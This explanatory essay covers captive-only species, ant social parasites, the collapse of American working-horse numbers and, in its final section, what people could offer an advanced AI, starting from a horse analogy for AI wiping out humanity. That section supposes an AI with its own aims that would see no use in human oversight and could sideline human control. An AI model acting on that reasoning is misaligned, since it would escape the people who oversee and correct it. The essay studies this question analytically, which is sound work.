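Such collections have saved a few species. By the nineteenth century, the last herd of milu, a Chinese deer also known as Père David's deer, lived in the emperor's hunting park near Beijing. Floods and soldiers destroyed that herd, but some deer had already gone to Europe, and an English duke gathered the remaining 18 on his estate. Descendants of those deer went back to China in the 1980s, and more than 9,000 milu now live there, according to *Extinct in the Wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023).

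Smith and colleagues searched for every species that had depended entirely on human care in zoos, aquariums, botanic gardens or seed banks at some time since 1950.

| Status in 2022 | Animals | Plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still dependent on human care | 33 | 39 | 72 |
| Living in the wild again | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Extinct | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| All species | 52 | 43 | 95 |

Nearly half of the 23 species that no longer depend on care died out. That share overstates how often captive breeding fails, because some of the extinct species never had a breeding group in captivity. The last Pinta giant tortoise, Lonesome George, lived without a mate of his own species for 40 years. Keepers on Christmas Island caught only three whiptail-skinks, all female. But some established groups did fail, including those of a South American freshwater snail, which died out in 2011 when disease spread through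 the facilities that held it.

Most of the surviving populations are very small. Smith and colleagues found figures for 30 of the animal species, and half of these had fewer than 500 individuals. Geneticists recommend that at least 500 animals contribute to each new generation, to limit the loss of genetic diversity. In captive populations of threatened animals, typically only about a quarter contribute, so a safe population needs about 1,900. About 80 per cent of the animal species had fewer than that. Most also lived at four or fewer institutions, so a single fire or bankruptcy could do great damage.

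Zoos and botanic gardens pay for most of this care with entrance fees, donations and public money. About 500 institutions hold at least one of the species. Governments run other programmes, and private hobbyists also keep some of the animals. *Getting off to a good start*, a paper on a Spanish newt, lists high cost and poor success in reintroductions among the usual drawbacks of captive breeding.

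People have paid for about 40 years to keep the black-footed ferret of North America, an animal that offers them almost no material return. According to *Using hair cortisol analysis to understand the biological factors*, biologists caught the last 24 wild ferrets between 1985 and 1987, and only seven count as genetic founders of the present population. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has overseen their breeding ever since. According to *Evolving conservation* (2026), these founders have led to well over 11,000 births, but only about 650 ferrets are alive today, in captivity and in the wild.

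Few of these species could attract enough visitors to cover the cost of keeping them. Hardly anyone goes to a zoo to see Polynesian tree snails, yet zoos have bred them for decades and returned ten species to their home islands. But one of the largest captive populations was of a species that made money for its keepers. In 2022, when the scimitar-horned oryx, an African antelope, was still officially extinct in the wild, ranchers in Texas were keeping thousands for trophy hunters.

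The wish to own a rare species can also help destroy it. Collectors of ornamental plants wiped out the wild populations of some southern African cycads, which are palm-like plants. *An Update on Status and Conservation of the Przewalski's Horse* names Western demand for captive animals as one important reason this horse died out in the wild. Zoos and parks then nearly lost the horse too. After the Second World War they had 31, only nine of which could breed.

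### Which species do people choose?

People give more of this care to some species than to others. *Mammalian Collection on Noah's Ark* compares the mammal families that zoos hold with ratings of how attractive people find them. Zoos are more likely to keep families of larger and more attractive animals, and they keep them in larger numbers. They are also more likely to keep families with large brains for their body size, but not in larger numbers. This preference is partly commercial, since zoos need visitors, but it still reflects what visitors like.

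People also seem to favour animals that resemble them. Grueter and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Aurélien Miralles and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of living things. Some participants chose the one whose feelings they understood better, and others chose the one they would save. On average, both empathy and willingness to save were lower for species more distantly related to people. Participants gave up nothing by choosing a photograph, so this is weaker evidence than the holdings of zoos.

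The species in greatest need show a similar pattern. Smith and colleagues found that conservationists had tried to return 60 per cent of the captive-only animal species to the wild, but only 26 per cent of the plant species. They suggest that plants receive less attention and money. The animals without a studbook, a record of parentage that helps keepers avoid inbreeding, were all fish, amphibians or invertebrates. The reason may be more practical than a matter of preference, because keepers breed these animals in groups and often cannot tell who the parents are.

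Zoos may stop keeping even the favoured species. *A standardized dataset for conservation prioritization of songbirds to support CITES* covers a network of more than 1,200 zoos and similar organisations, which now keep 892 of the 1,910 songbird species they have kept since 1873. In Mongabay's *Last chance study highlights perilous state of extinct in the wild species* (2023), Smith says that species living only in captivity get surprisingly little attention. Nobody routinely monitors these species, because the organisation that lists threatened species assesses wild populations.

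### Ants and fish that keep other species

Leafcutter ants cannot live on the leaves they collect, so they chew them into a pulp, grow a fungus on it and eat the swollen tips that the fungus produces. They also remove competing moulds. A young queen takes a pellet of the fungus when she leaves to found a nest, so the crop spreads with the colony. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* (Brooker, Casey and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence that ants first tended fungi in rainforests. The fungi came to depend on them fully in dry habitats, where they could not easily survive outside a nest.

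Other ants tend aphids, small insects that suck plant sap and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew. The ants drink the honeydew and drive away ladybirds and other predators, but they also eat some of the aphids. In 2001 the Danish ecologist Joachim Offenberg reported that garden ants with another source of sugar tended fewer aphids and ate more of them. The economic explanation predicts this, because once the ants had a substitute for honeydew, an aphid was worth more to them as meat.

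Longfin damselfish on Caribbean reefs defend the patches of algae they feed on. Brooker and colleagues surveyed 143 longfin territories in Belize and found swarms of tiny mysid shrimps over 31 per cent of them. The shrimps gain protection from the damselfish. When the researchers removed the resident damselfish, other fish attacked the swarms far more often, but attacks did not rise significantly where the damselfish stayed.

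Fish with shrimps chase more intruders and feed less. They nevertheless had larger livers for their body weight, a sign of greater energy reserves, probably because the shrimps' waste fertilises the algae. In captivity, shrimps at about the density of wild swarms released substantial amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus in eight hours, and territories with shrimps had more of the brown algae that grow where nutrients are plentiful.

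Shrimps may simply choose healthier fish, but in a choice test they did not prefer the smell of fish that already had swarms. The damselfish also seemed to treat the shrimps as more than food. Damselfish eat small invertebrates, but in 15 hours of observation the researchers saw only three suspected attempts to eat the shrimps.

Brooker and colleagues call the relationship between the fish and the shrimps domestication, which they define as an exchange that benefits both sides. Under this definition, as under Diamond's, a useless animal cannot count as domestic, but they measured the benefit to the fish rather than assuming it. The fish do not control the shrimps' breeding, and the shrimps leave every night, so "domestication" may be too strong a word.

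### Guests that eat the young

Ants also feed animals that only harm them. According to *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics*, about 10,000 species of insects and other arthropods live as social parasites of ants. *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Dinarda dentata* describes nest guests ranging from animals that live on scraps to beetles that the ants groom and feed even though the beetles eat the ants' young.

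*Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Lomechusoides strumosus* (Hölldobler, Kwapich and Haight, 2018) describes how one of these beetles gets into an ant nest. The first ants to meet the beetle are often aggressive. It holds out its legs and the tip of its abdomen, and the ants lick them and calm down. After 5 to 20 minutes, it lets them reach tufts of hair along its sides, where glands release another substance. An ant then grips the tufts, the beetle folds its legs against its body like a pupa, and the ant carries it to the chamber where the colony raises its young. There the beetle eats the young, and the workers feed it as well.

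To measure this feeding, the team gave ants radioactive honey water and put them with beetles. After a day, beetles kept with familiar ants contained about as much of the food as the ants did. The beetles gave almost nothing back. When beetles that had eaten the food spent two days with unfed ants, only about 4 per cent of it passed to the ants, probably in waste or secretions.

Researchers long disputed why ants accept such a guest. Erich Wasmann, who published on the beetles for three decades, thought that ants had a special instinct to care for them, became addicted to their secretions and even bred the ones they liked best. In 1948 Karl Hölldobler accepted Wasmann's observations but rejected his evolutionary explanation. The 2018 paper concludes that the beetles most likely imitate the chemical signals that ant larvae use to get care, perhaps in an exaggerated form. It does not identify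 the chemical, so this is an inference from the ants' behaviour.

The beetles probably do the colony considerable harm. Wasmann found that colonies with many beetles produced deformed workers and fewer winged males and queens. Another naturalist, Horace Donisthorpe, could not confirm the link with deformed workers, although he had less data.

The evidence of harm is better for an African moth. In *A cuckoo-like parasitic moth leads African weaver ant colonies to their ruin* (2016), Dejean, Orivel and colleagues found the moth's caterpillars in 32 of 205 weaver ant colonies. The moth lays its eggs on the ants' nest, and workers carry the newly hatched caterpillars inside and place them among the ants' young. The larger caterpillars beg almost constantly.

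In nine hours of observation, workers fed each caterpillar about 161 times. In colonies without caterpillars, they fed the queen about 97 times, though each of her feeds lasted longer. Infested colonies held between 44 and 359 large caterpillars, and their workers neglected the queen. She lost weight, stopped laying and died. Without her the workers could produce only males, so the colony died out.

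Weaver ants are selective about which caterpillars they care for. Workers gently pulled in 20 caterpillars that the researchers moved to another nest of the same colony, but killed all 20 that were moved to a different colony. Caterpillars apparently take on the smell of their home colony, and ants care for a begging animal only if it also smells familiar.

Ants similarly take in the caterpillars of some European butterflies. *The Microbiome of the Maculinea-Myrmica Host-Parasite Interaction* describes how the caterpillars drop from their food plant and wait for ants to carry them home. Workers then feed the caterpillars of two of the species for 11 or 23 months, treating them as ant larvae. These caterpillars make sounds more like a queen's than a worker's. According to *The Pied Piper*, this raises their rank in the colony and helps them get fed, and get rescued when something disturbs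 the nest.

### Care that evolved for offspring

Worker ants help their colony survive by feeding larvae, so ants have evolved to respond strongly to the signals of young. The beetle exploits this response and the ants' imperfect recognition of larvae. Being more selective could harm the colony more than the occasional parasite does, because ants might sometimes refuse to feed real larvae.

Something similar may happen with people and pets. In 1943 Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, proposed that certain infant features, such as a large head, big eyes and round cheeks, make adults want to care for a child. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested this in 2009 by altering photographs of babies. Students rated the more infant-like faces as cuter and reported a stronger urge to look after the babies. In 2014 Marta Borgi and colleagues found that young children also rated dogs and cats with exaggerated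 infant features as cuter.

Looking at pictures is very different from feeding an animal for fifteen years, but adoptions provide some evidence. In 2013 Bridget Waller and colleagues filmed 27 dogs in British shelters. Dogs that raised their inner eyebrows more often, which makes the eyes look bigger, were adopted sooner. The sample was small, and the researchers did not control which dogs made the expression.

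People also care for animals that aren't cute, such as snakes, tarantulas and fish. Grueter and colleagues point out that owners may want novelty, beauty or status as well as something to look after.

Their evidence from other primates mostly counts against a simple version of Lorenz's idea. They collected 427 reports of these primates interacting socially with other species. If infant features were the main trigger for friendliness, adults should have been friendlier to young animals. In the 81 friendly cases with a known age, adults chose adults 44 times and young animals 37 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adult females, who do most of the caring in most primate species, chose adults 25 times and young animals 9 times.

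This is weak evidence about pets, because the reports include photographs and videos of unusual friendships, and much of the contact was brief grooming between neighbouring species. Mothers may also have kept their young out of reach. Longer care is rare, but a group of wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil adopted an infant marmoset, a much smaller monkey, which stayed for at least ten months. Two females in turn looked after it.

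Pet owners also differ from ants in knowing that the animal is not their child. They can decide how much to spend on it, prevent it from breeding or give it away. Even if pets do exploit parental feelings, they rarely ruin their keepers as the moth ruins a colony.

### Do pets benefit their owners?

The psychologist John Archer argued in 1997 that pets manipulate responses that evolved mainly for human relationships, especially those between parents and children. On this view, a pet is biologically more like a nest guest than livestock, because it diverts resources from its owner's family.

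Others think owners benefit in ways that are easy to overlook. Grueter and colleagues list better fitness, social contact, companionship and stress relief as possible gains. They also describe the idea that caring for pets gives girls practice for motherhood. In Western countries, interest in pets is generally strongest among girls aged 8 to 12, particularly those without younger siblings. This pattern fits the idea but does not show that girls who had pets later raise more surviving children.

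The medical evidence on whether pets improve health is mixed. A 2019 review of studies covering about 3.8 million people found that dog owners were 24 per cent less likely to die during the follow-up periods. But people who are already healthy, active and well off are more likely to get a dog, and the review could not fully separate this from any effect of the dog. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, compared more than 5,000 Californian children with and without pets. Those with pets were healthier, but the advantage largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for family income and other differences.

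Assigning pets at random avoids this problem. In 2001 Karen Allen and colleagues did this with 48 stockbrokers who had high blood pressure, giving half of them a dog or cat. Six months later, the new owners' blood pressure rose less under stress than the others' did. The trial was small, and everyone in it had agreed to take a pet, so it is weak evidence about people who do not want one.

### Is affection itself a use?

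A defender of the economic explanation could answer all these examples by using "useful" in the looser sense, which counts pleasure and religious merit as returns. That sense often describes reasonably well why people pay, but hardly any example could then refute the claim.

Weaver ant workers that feed caterpillars are satisfying an urge to feed, much as a devoted pet owner might be. If satisfying an urge counts as a return, the caterpillars are useful to the ants even while the queen starves. By the same reasoning, if ants were addicted to their beetles, as Wasmann thought, the beetles were useful to them too.

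A defender of the usefulness condition could instead count only benefits to the keeper's survival and reproduction. This version is testable, and it is false for ants, which maintain beetles and caterpillars that don't provide such benefits. For pets, the evidence on whether owners benefit in this way is unsettled.

Counting only material returns gives the clearest test of the economic explanation. It has real exceptions by that test, and they are fairly common when counted by species. Besides budgerigars and goldfish, breeders maintain domestic strains of many other cage birds and aquarium fish for their looks or song. There might be about as many of these species as the few dozen that people domesticated for food or work.

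Animals that give their keepers nothing material make up a small share of domestic animals by weight. Researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute estimated in 2023 that the world's domestic mammals weigh about 630 million tonnes. Dogs account for about 20 million tonnes and cats for about 2 million, together roughly 3.5 per cent, and many of those dogs are strays or working animals. Zoos hold seven million animals, compared with the world's 1.5 billion cattle and more than 25 billion chickens.

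Size and cost explain much of this difference. A budgerigar eats a few grams of seed a day, so almost any household can afford to keep one that gives nothing material back. A cow eats thousands of times that weight of food, and very few people keep cows only for company.

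## What happens to a kept species when its work is no longer needed?

Horses cost about as much to feed as cows, and for most of their history people have kept them mainly for riding and pulling. Engines took over nearly all of that work in the twentieth century. The United States has the best records of what followed, though they usually count horses together with mules, the infertile offspring of a mare and a male donkey.

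### The rise and fall of the working horse

Steam engines at first increased the demand for horses. The historian Matthew Lowenstein notes that some people expected canals, railways and even bicycles to make horses useless. Trains replaced the teams that hauled coaches and freight between cities, but goods and passengers still had to be carted from the station. Traffic grew so much that these short trips needed more horses than the long ones had. Economists would call horses and railways complements, because more of one made the other more valuable. Farms also needed horses to pull the new reaping and binding machines.

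The number of horses on American farms rose from about 10 million in 1880 to 18 million in 1900, while the length of railway track roughly doubled. Farmers were also ploughing up new land in the West, so machines explain only part of the increase.

Petrol engines had a different effect because a lorry could travel from door to door and a tractor could work in a field. Even so, they replaced horses one task at a time. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes how early tractors could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. A model that could weed this way went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres, which made tractors better at hauling, followed in the 1930s. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

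Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives a series that covers the whole change:

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Compared with 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | −19% |
| 1910 | 24.0 | −9% |
| 1915 | 26.5 | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 | −5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −29% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −47% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −71% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | −88% |

Other counts of horses and mules differ slightly. Olmstead and Rhode put the peak at 26.7 million in 1918. *Livestock and Livestock Products*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), reports a fall from more than 25 million in 1920 to fewer than 3 million in 1959. *Less Horses*, a newspaper item from 1944, says horses peaked in 1915 and mules in 1925. Most mules worked in the South, where farmers were slower to buy tractors.

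These figures seem to cover only animals on farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite separate estimates for the rest, most of which worked in towns and mines. The number of these non-farm animals fell by 89 per cent, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Tractors can't explain that, so motor vehicles must have been the main cause. On farms the same percentage decline took about three times as long.

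### Fewer foals, and later more slaughter

Owners can shrink a herd by killing animals or by breeding fewer of them. In the first decades, American horse owners mostly bred fewer. Olmstead and Rhode found that breeders cut back when the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of rearing one. A lasting 10 per cent drop in this ratio led to roughly 7 to 9 per cent fewer foals per horse. By the mid-1920s the main breeding states typically had fewer than a third as many licensed stallions and male donkeys as ten years earlier.

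In 1931 the USDA estimated that farmers needed about 1.3 million foals a year to maintain their herds but were producing only half that number, a shortfall of about 650,000 a year. In Kilby's series, the population fell by an average of about 640,000 a year between 1925 and 1930, so the shortage of foals can account for nearly all of the decline in those years without any rise in the death rate. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the average age of horses and mules also rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

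Slaughter became important later. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that in 1940 federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules, while the number on farms fell by 314,000. Between 1948 and 1958, the number killed equalled about 40 per cent of the decline. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

Csorba's table shows that the number of animals he describes as "disappearing" from farms each year is only the difference between one year's total and the next. Mares were still bearing some foals, so more animals than this must have died or left, and inspected slaughter made up less than 40 per cent of the losses. Slaughter's true share could be higher, because his figures leave out uninspected plants.

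Some owners kept horses they could have sold for slaughter. Olmstead and Rhode think affection was one reason many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. But fondness for a particular horse gave farmers no reason to breed a replacement. Affection therefore helped horses that were already alive but did little to maintain the horse population.

### Did more than 80 per cent disappear?

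Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, use horses as a warning. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page in the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to their book, they write that the horse population fell by "upwards of 80 percent" from a peak around 1910.

The figure is right for the low point, and even slightly understates the loss. Kilby's series shows a fall of 88 per cent from a peak in 1915. The 1960 count missed many riding horses kept off farms, but it would have had to miss more than two million of them to bring the loss below 80 per cent.

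Yudkowsky and Soares also write of a "massive upsurge in death", which is only partly right. In the 1920s the population shrank because breeders produced too few foals. By the early 1950s it was falling by about an eighth in a single year, so the death rate was probably about twice what the USDA's 1931 estimate implies. But the herd was much smaller by then, so annual deaths may have been no higher than before.

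Kilby concludes that the US horse population was lowest in the 1950s and has partly recovered since. The USDA estimated 5.3 million horses, donkeys and mules in 1999, and the American Horse Council estimated 9.2 million horses in 2003. Kilby thinks the Council's figure is closer to the truth because its survey reached more kinds of owner. The Council is a lobbying group with an interest in a high number, but its later estimates have been lower. EquiManagement's *Trends in the Equine Industry* gives its 2017 figure as about 7.2 million. Depending on which count is right, the United States has roughly 65 to 80 per cent fewer horses than in 1915.

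### Which horses remained?

In 2003, according to the Council's figures, 42 per cent of American horses were used mainly for recreation, 29 per cent for shows and competitions, and 9 per cent for racing. The remaining 19 per cent included those that worked on farms and ranches. Racehorses can earn money for their owners, but only because people enjoy watching races or betting on them.

Horses and mules were doing much less farm work by the 1950s. Csorba reports that about a third of American farms still worked a horse or mule on at least one day in 1956, but two-thirds of those did so on fewer than ten days. Many of the animals were on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, which had too few acres to justify the cost of a tractor. The Amish, a Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, still farm with horses. Kilby estimated that they had at least 47,000 horses and mules,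 assuming that they owned as many per person as Americans did in 1910.

Many owners now see their horses as companions. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* describes a survey of almost 28,000 people involved with horses in 116 countries. Two-thirds called their horse a partner or family member, and only 1 per cent called it a work animal. The survey was about horses in sport, so it probably reached few people who still use them to plough or pull carts.

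Until the 1960s, anyone could round up the ownerless horses that roamed the American West and sell them for pet food. Since 1971, federal law has protected those on much of the public land there. The government removes some to prevent overgrazing and offers them for adoption. Kilby reports that in 2006 about 32,000 horses and donkeys lived on the range and 26,000 in government holding facilities. Holding animals took about half of the programme's $39.6 million budget in 2005. By the mid-2020s, the government was holding more than 60,000.

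Most of the remaining horses are not of the breeds that pulled ploughs. In a 1998 USDA survey, draught breeds made up about 5 per cent of horses. The most common breed was the quarter horse, which ranchers had used to herd cattle and which also suits pleasure riding. The species survived largely because some breeds were good for something other than pulling.

### Oxen, rare breeds and mink

Cattle also lost their work to machines, but unlike horses, they still had other profitable uses. The number of cattle in the United States rose from about 70 million in 1920 to 132 million in 1975. Cattle benefited from the decline in horses. Farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, but only 5 million in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode add that most of the pasture horses no longer needed went to beef and dairy cattle.

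In India the loss of work affected mainly male cattle. Draught animals supplied nearly half of farm power in the early 1970s but less than a tenth by 2010. Between the 2012 and 2019 livestock censuses, the number of male cattle fell by 30 per cent, from about 68 million to 47 million. The number of females rose by 18 per cent, to about 145 million, because cows still gave milk. Many states restrict slaughter, so farmers often turn unwanted males loose, as they do unproductive cows. The government subsidises semen that produces about 90 per cent female calves, so that far fewer males are conceived.

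Farmers may stop keeping a breed even while its species thrives, because another breed can replace it. Dairy farmers in many countries have switched from local cattle to Holsteins, which give more milk. In 2015 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) listed about 8,800 breeds of farm mammals and birds. It classed 17 per cent as at risk of extinction and 7 per cent as already extinct, and nearly 100 breeds had died out since 2000. It had too little information to judge another 58 per cent, so the number at risk is probably higher.

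Breeders in western France kept the Poitou, a large, shaggy donkey, almost entirely to father mules. After tractors ended the demand for mules, a survey in 1977 found only 44 of the donkeys. Enthusiasts and public breeding programmes have since raised the number to several hundred. As with the horse, people were willing to save the breed for its own sake, but in much smaller numbers than farmers had kept for work.

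Mink farming shows how quickly people can give up a kept population when keeping it becomes dangerous and less profitable. In November 2020 the Danish government ordered farmers to kill all of the country's mink, at least 15 million animals, because a variant of the coronavirus had spread from mink to people. It banned mink farming until the end of 2022, and only a handful of farmers started again. Pelt prices had already fallen by more than half since 2013, so many farmers had little financial reason to return. The Netherlands closed its last mink farms in early 2021. The American mink is not at risk of extinction, since it is common in the wild in North America and escaped animals have spread across much of Europe.

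### Why hatcheries kill male chicks

People also treat animals of the same species differently according to their use. Hatcheries that supply egg farms kill roughly seven billion male chicks a year worldwide, usually within a day of hatching. The males cannot lay eggs, and they grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

Male chicks were more useful a century ago. Farmers then commonly kept the same breeds for eggs and meat, and ate or sold the young cockerels. During the twentieth century, breeders developed separate strains for each purpose. A modern meat chicken reaches slaughter weight in about six weeks, while a male from a laying strain takes more than twice as long and yields less meat. Breeding hens to lay more eggs therefore left farmers with no use for the males of those strains.

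Germany banned the killing of day-old male chicks in 2022, and France followed a year later with some exemptions. Some German farms now raise the males for meat and charge more for the hens' eggs to cover the loss. Many hatcheries instead find out an embryo's sex before it hatches. In brown-feathered laying strains, males and females differ in colour, which a camera can detect through the shell about 13 days into the 21-day incubation. Other methods test a drop of fluid from the egg several days earlier. By early 2025, more than a quarter of the laying hens in the European Union came from eggs sexed before hatching.

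Sexing the eggs may spare the chicks pain, but the hatchery still destroys the males, as eggs instead of chicks. The farms that do raise males depend on a law or on customers who will pay extra.

### Does keeping have to pay?

American horses are a counterexample to the strict claim that people keep a population only as long as it gives them a material return. Most owners have not needed their horses for work for more than sixty years, yet there are far more horses than in 1960 because enough people enjoyed riding and could afford it.

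Usefulness still had a large effect on how many horses people kept. The United States had about one horse or mule for every four people in 1910 and about one horse for every 32 in 2003, although Americans had become much richer. A family that rides for pleasure may want two or three horses, while demand for working horses had grown with the amount of farmland and freight. Lowenstein argues that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to go on using so much land to grow their feed.

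Counting surviving species understates the harm when animals are no longer useful, because a species can survive a large fall in numbers. The number of horses and mules in America had fallen by nearly nine-tenths by 1960, but a few million horses are more than enough to keep the species from dying out. Even a few hundred Poitou donkeys can keep a breed going for a time.

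## What could people offer an advanced AI?

Horses survived the loss of their work because people enjoyed riding them. People living alongside an advanced AI would also need to offer something it could not get more easily elsewhere. By definition, an advanced AI does nearly every task better and more efficiently than people do, so what they could offer depends on which tasks remain and how long the AI would take to build substitutes. There are five plausible candidates for what people could offer.

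| Contribution | What an AI would need to replace it |
|---|---|
| Physical labour, including the upkeep of power plants and chip factories | Robots that do general physical work and can build and repair each other |
| Research and judgement | A way to choose problems and check answers without human help |
| Information about minds and history | Good records, and a sample of people or accurate simulations of them |
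| Legal standing and ownership | Laws that let software own property, or enough power to ignore the law |
| Company and amusement | Artificial companions it likes as much, or no wish for company |

### Who keeps the machines running?

Physical labour is the human contribution that today's AI most needs. People mine the materials for its hardware, then build, power and repair that hardware. A machine that prints the most advanced chips has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Without these workers, an AI would soon lose electricity, and later its chips would wear out and not be replaced.

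Robots are improving quickly but are still poor general workers. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 tasks for robots, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within four months. But its robots succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and almost always took four to ten times as long as a person. They also had to learn each task separately, and needed 176 demonstrations to learn to turn a sock inside out. Holson published a harder list in January 2026, which included making a bed, and seven months later nobody had announced a solution to any of the new tasks.

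Robots do better at one simple job in one place. *New Labor Clocks In*, from City News Service, reports that about a dozen humanoid robots at a Chinese car-parts factory have handled more than 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98 per cent. Each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. A robot working round the clock would do slightly more in a day than a person on an eight-hour shift, but after a year these robots had run for only about 1,000 hours. The article puts welding, painting and wiring in car factories at least eight years away.

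Price is a smaller obstacle than it was. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the equivalent of a robot that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs about $50,000. Spread over three years of continuous running, that is about $1.90 an hour. At Physical Intelligence's speeds and success rate, a robot would need roughly 8 to 19 hours to do an hour of human work, which would cost about $15 to $37. That is already close to many human wages, but the calculation leaves out repairs and applies only to tasks the robot can do. Few robots have reached the stage of doing such tasks, and more than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research.

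Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics company Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble copies of itself in less than two years. According to the Understanding AI article, the general problem is many years, perhaps decades, from being solved. Gajewski has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and even if he is right, such a robot would still need people to supply its motors, chips and metals.

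### Software that hires people

An AI without a body can try to hire people for physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) find, book and pay people for errands. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests sending someone to inspect a shop or collect a package.

RentAHuman has far more people looking for work than tasks for them to do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 listings on 20 February, with a median of 29 applications each and median pay of $25 per worker. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026), a reporter describes looking for work there and earning nothing. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 task listings by the end of May. Nearly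 half involved physical action, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Two rival sites were almost empty.

It is also unclear how often the employer is an AI. About a third of the February listings came through channels meant for software, but people can use those too, and the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303. In May, 676 listings had a human label and 72 had an agent or bot label, and those 72 came from only 20 account names. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a joke, but one that pointed to a real gap in what AI can do.

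Some of this work also helps close the gap. By the company's own account on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, people record household chores to train robots and help run an AI-managed laundromat. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, pays people to wear sensors while they work, and sometimes offers to cover their whole salary. Unlike working horses, which did nothing to bring about the tractor, these workers produce data that could let robots replace them.

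### Research and judgement

AI is much closer to replacing people in research whose results software can check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm every step. A person still has to confirm that the code proves the right statement.

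On the same day Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. So people can still compete on such problems, but much more slowly. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* (2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. In this comparison the person steers, but an AI that could choose its own course would not need a person to do that.

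People still direct most AI research too, though their share is shrinking. Anthropic had Claude rate the company's research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy. These figures need independent support because Claude was rating its own involvement.

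In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Most of the speed-up came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and people remained in control. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026).

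METR also warned that its measure favours tasks whose results are easy to verify. People probably have most left to offer on tasks that have no quick test, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. But some of their research work serves other people. A mathematician who confirms that a proof answers the original question, or a manager who sets a laboratory's priorities, keeps the AI's work in line with human wishes, which would be of no use to an AI with its own aims.

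### Do people and AI do better together?

If people and AI make different mistakes, a pair might outperform either alone, and an AI would gain by keeping its human partners. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments. On average, pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23).

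*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that adding AI improved people's performance where they were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding people worsened the AI's performance where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). It also cites a study in which radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions because they gave the predictions too little weight.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), so the average pair did better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately (*g* = −0.35). This is not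 good evidence that teamwork is getting worse, because the two analyses' margins of error overlap and the studies differ. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples.

Pairs of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but the result is relevant to how an AI might use people. In most of the experiments, a person made the final decision and could overrule better advice. An advanced AI would decide for itself when to consult people, and could limit this to tasks where they helped. The pairs' losses are therefore stronger evidence against human control than against human usefulness. But the pairs gained on tasks where people were stronger than the AI, and there will be fewer of those tasks as AI improves.

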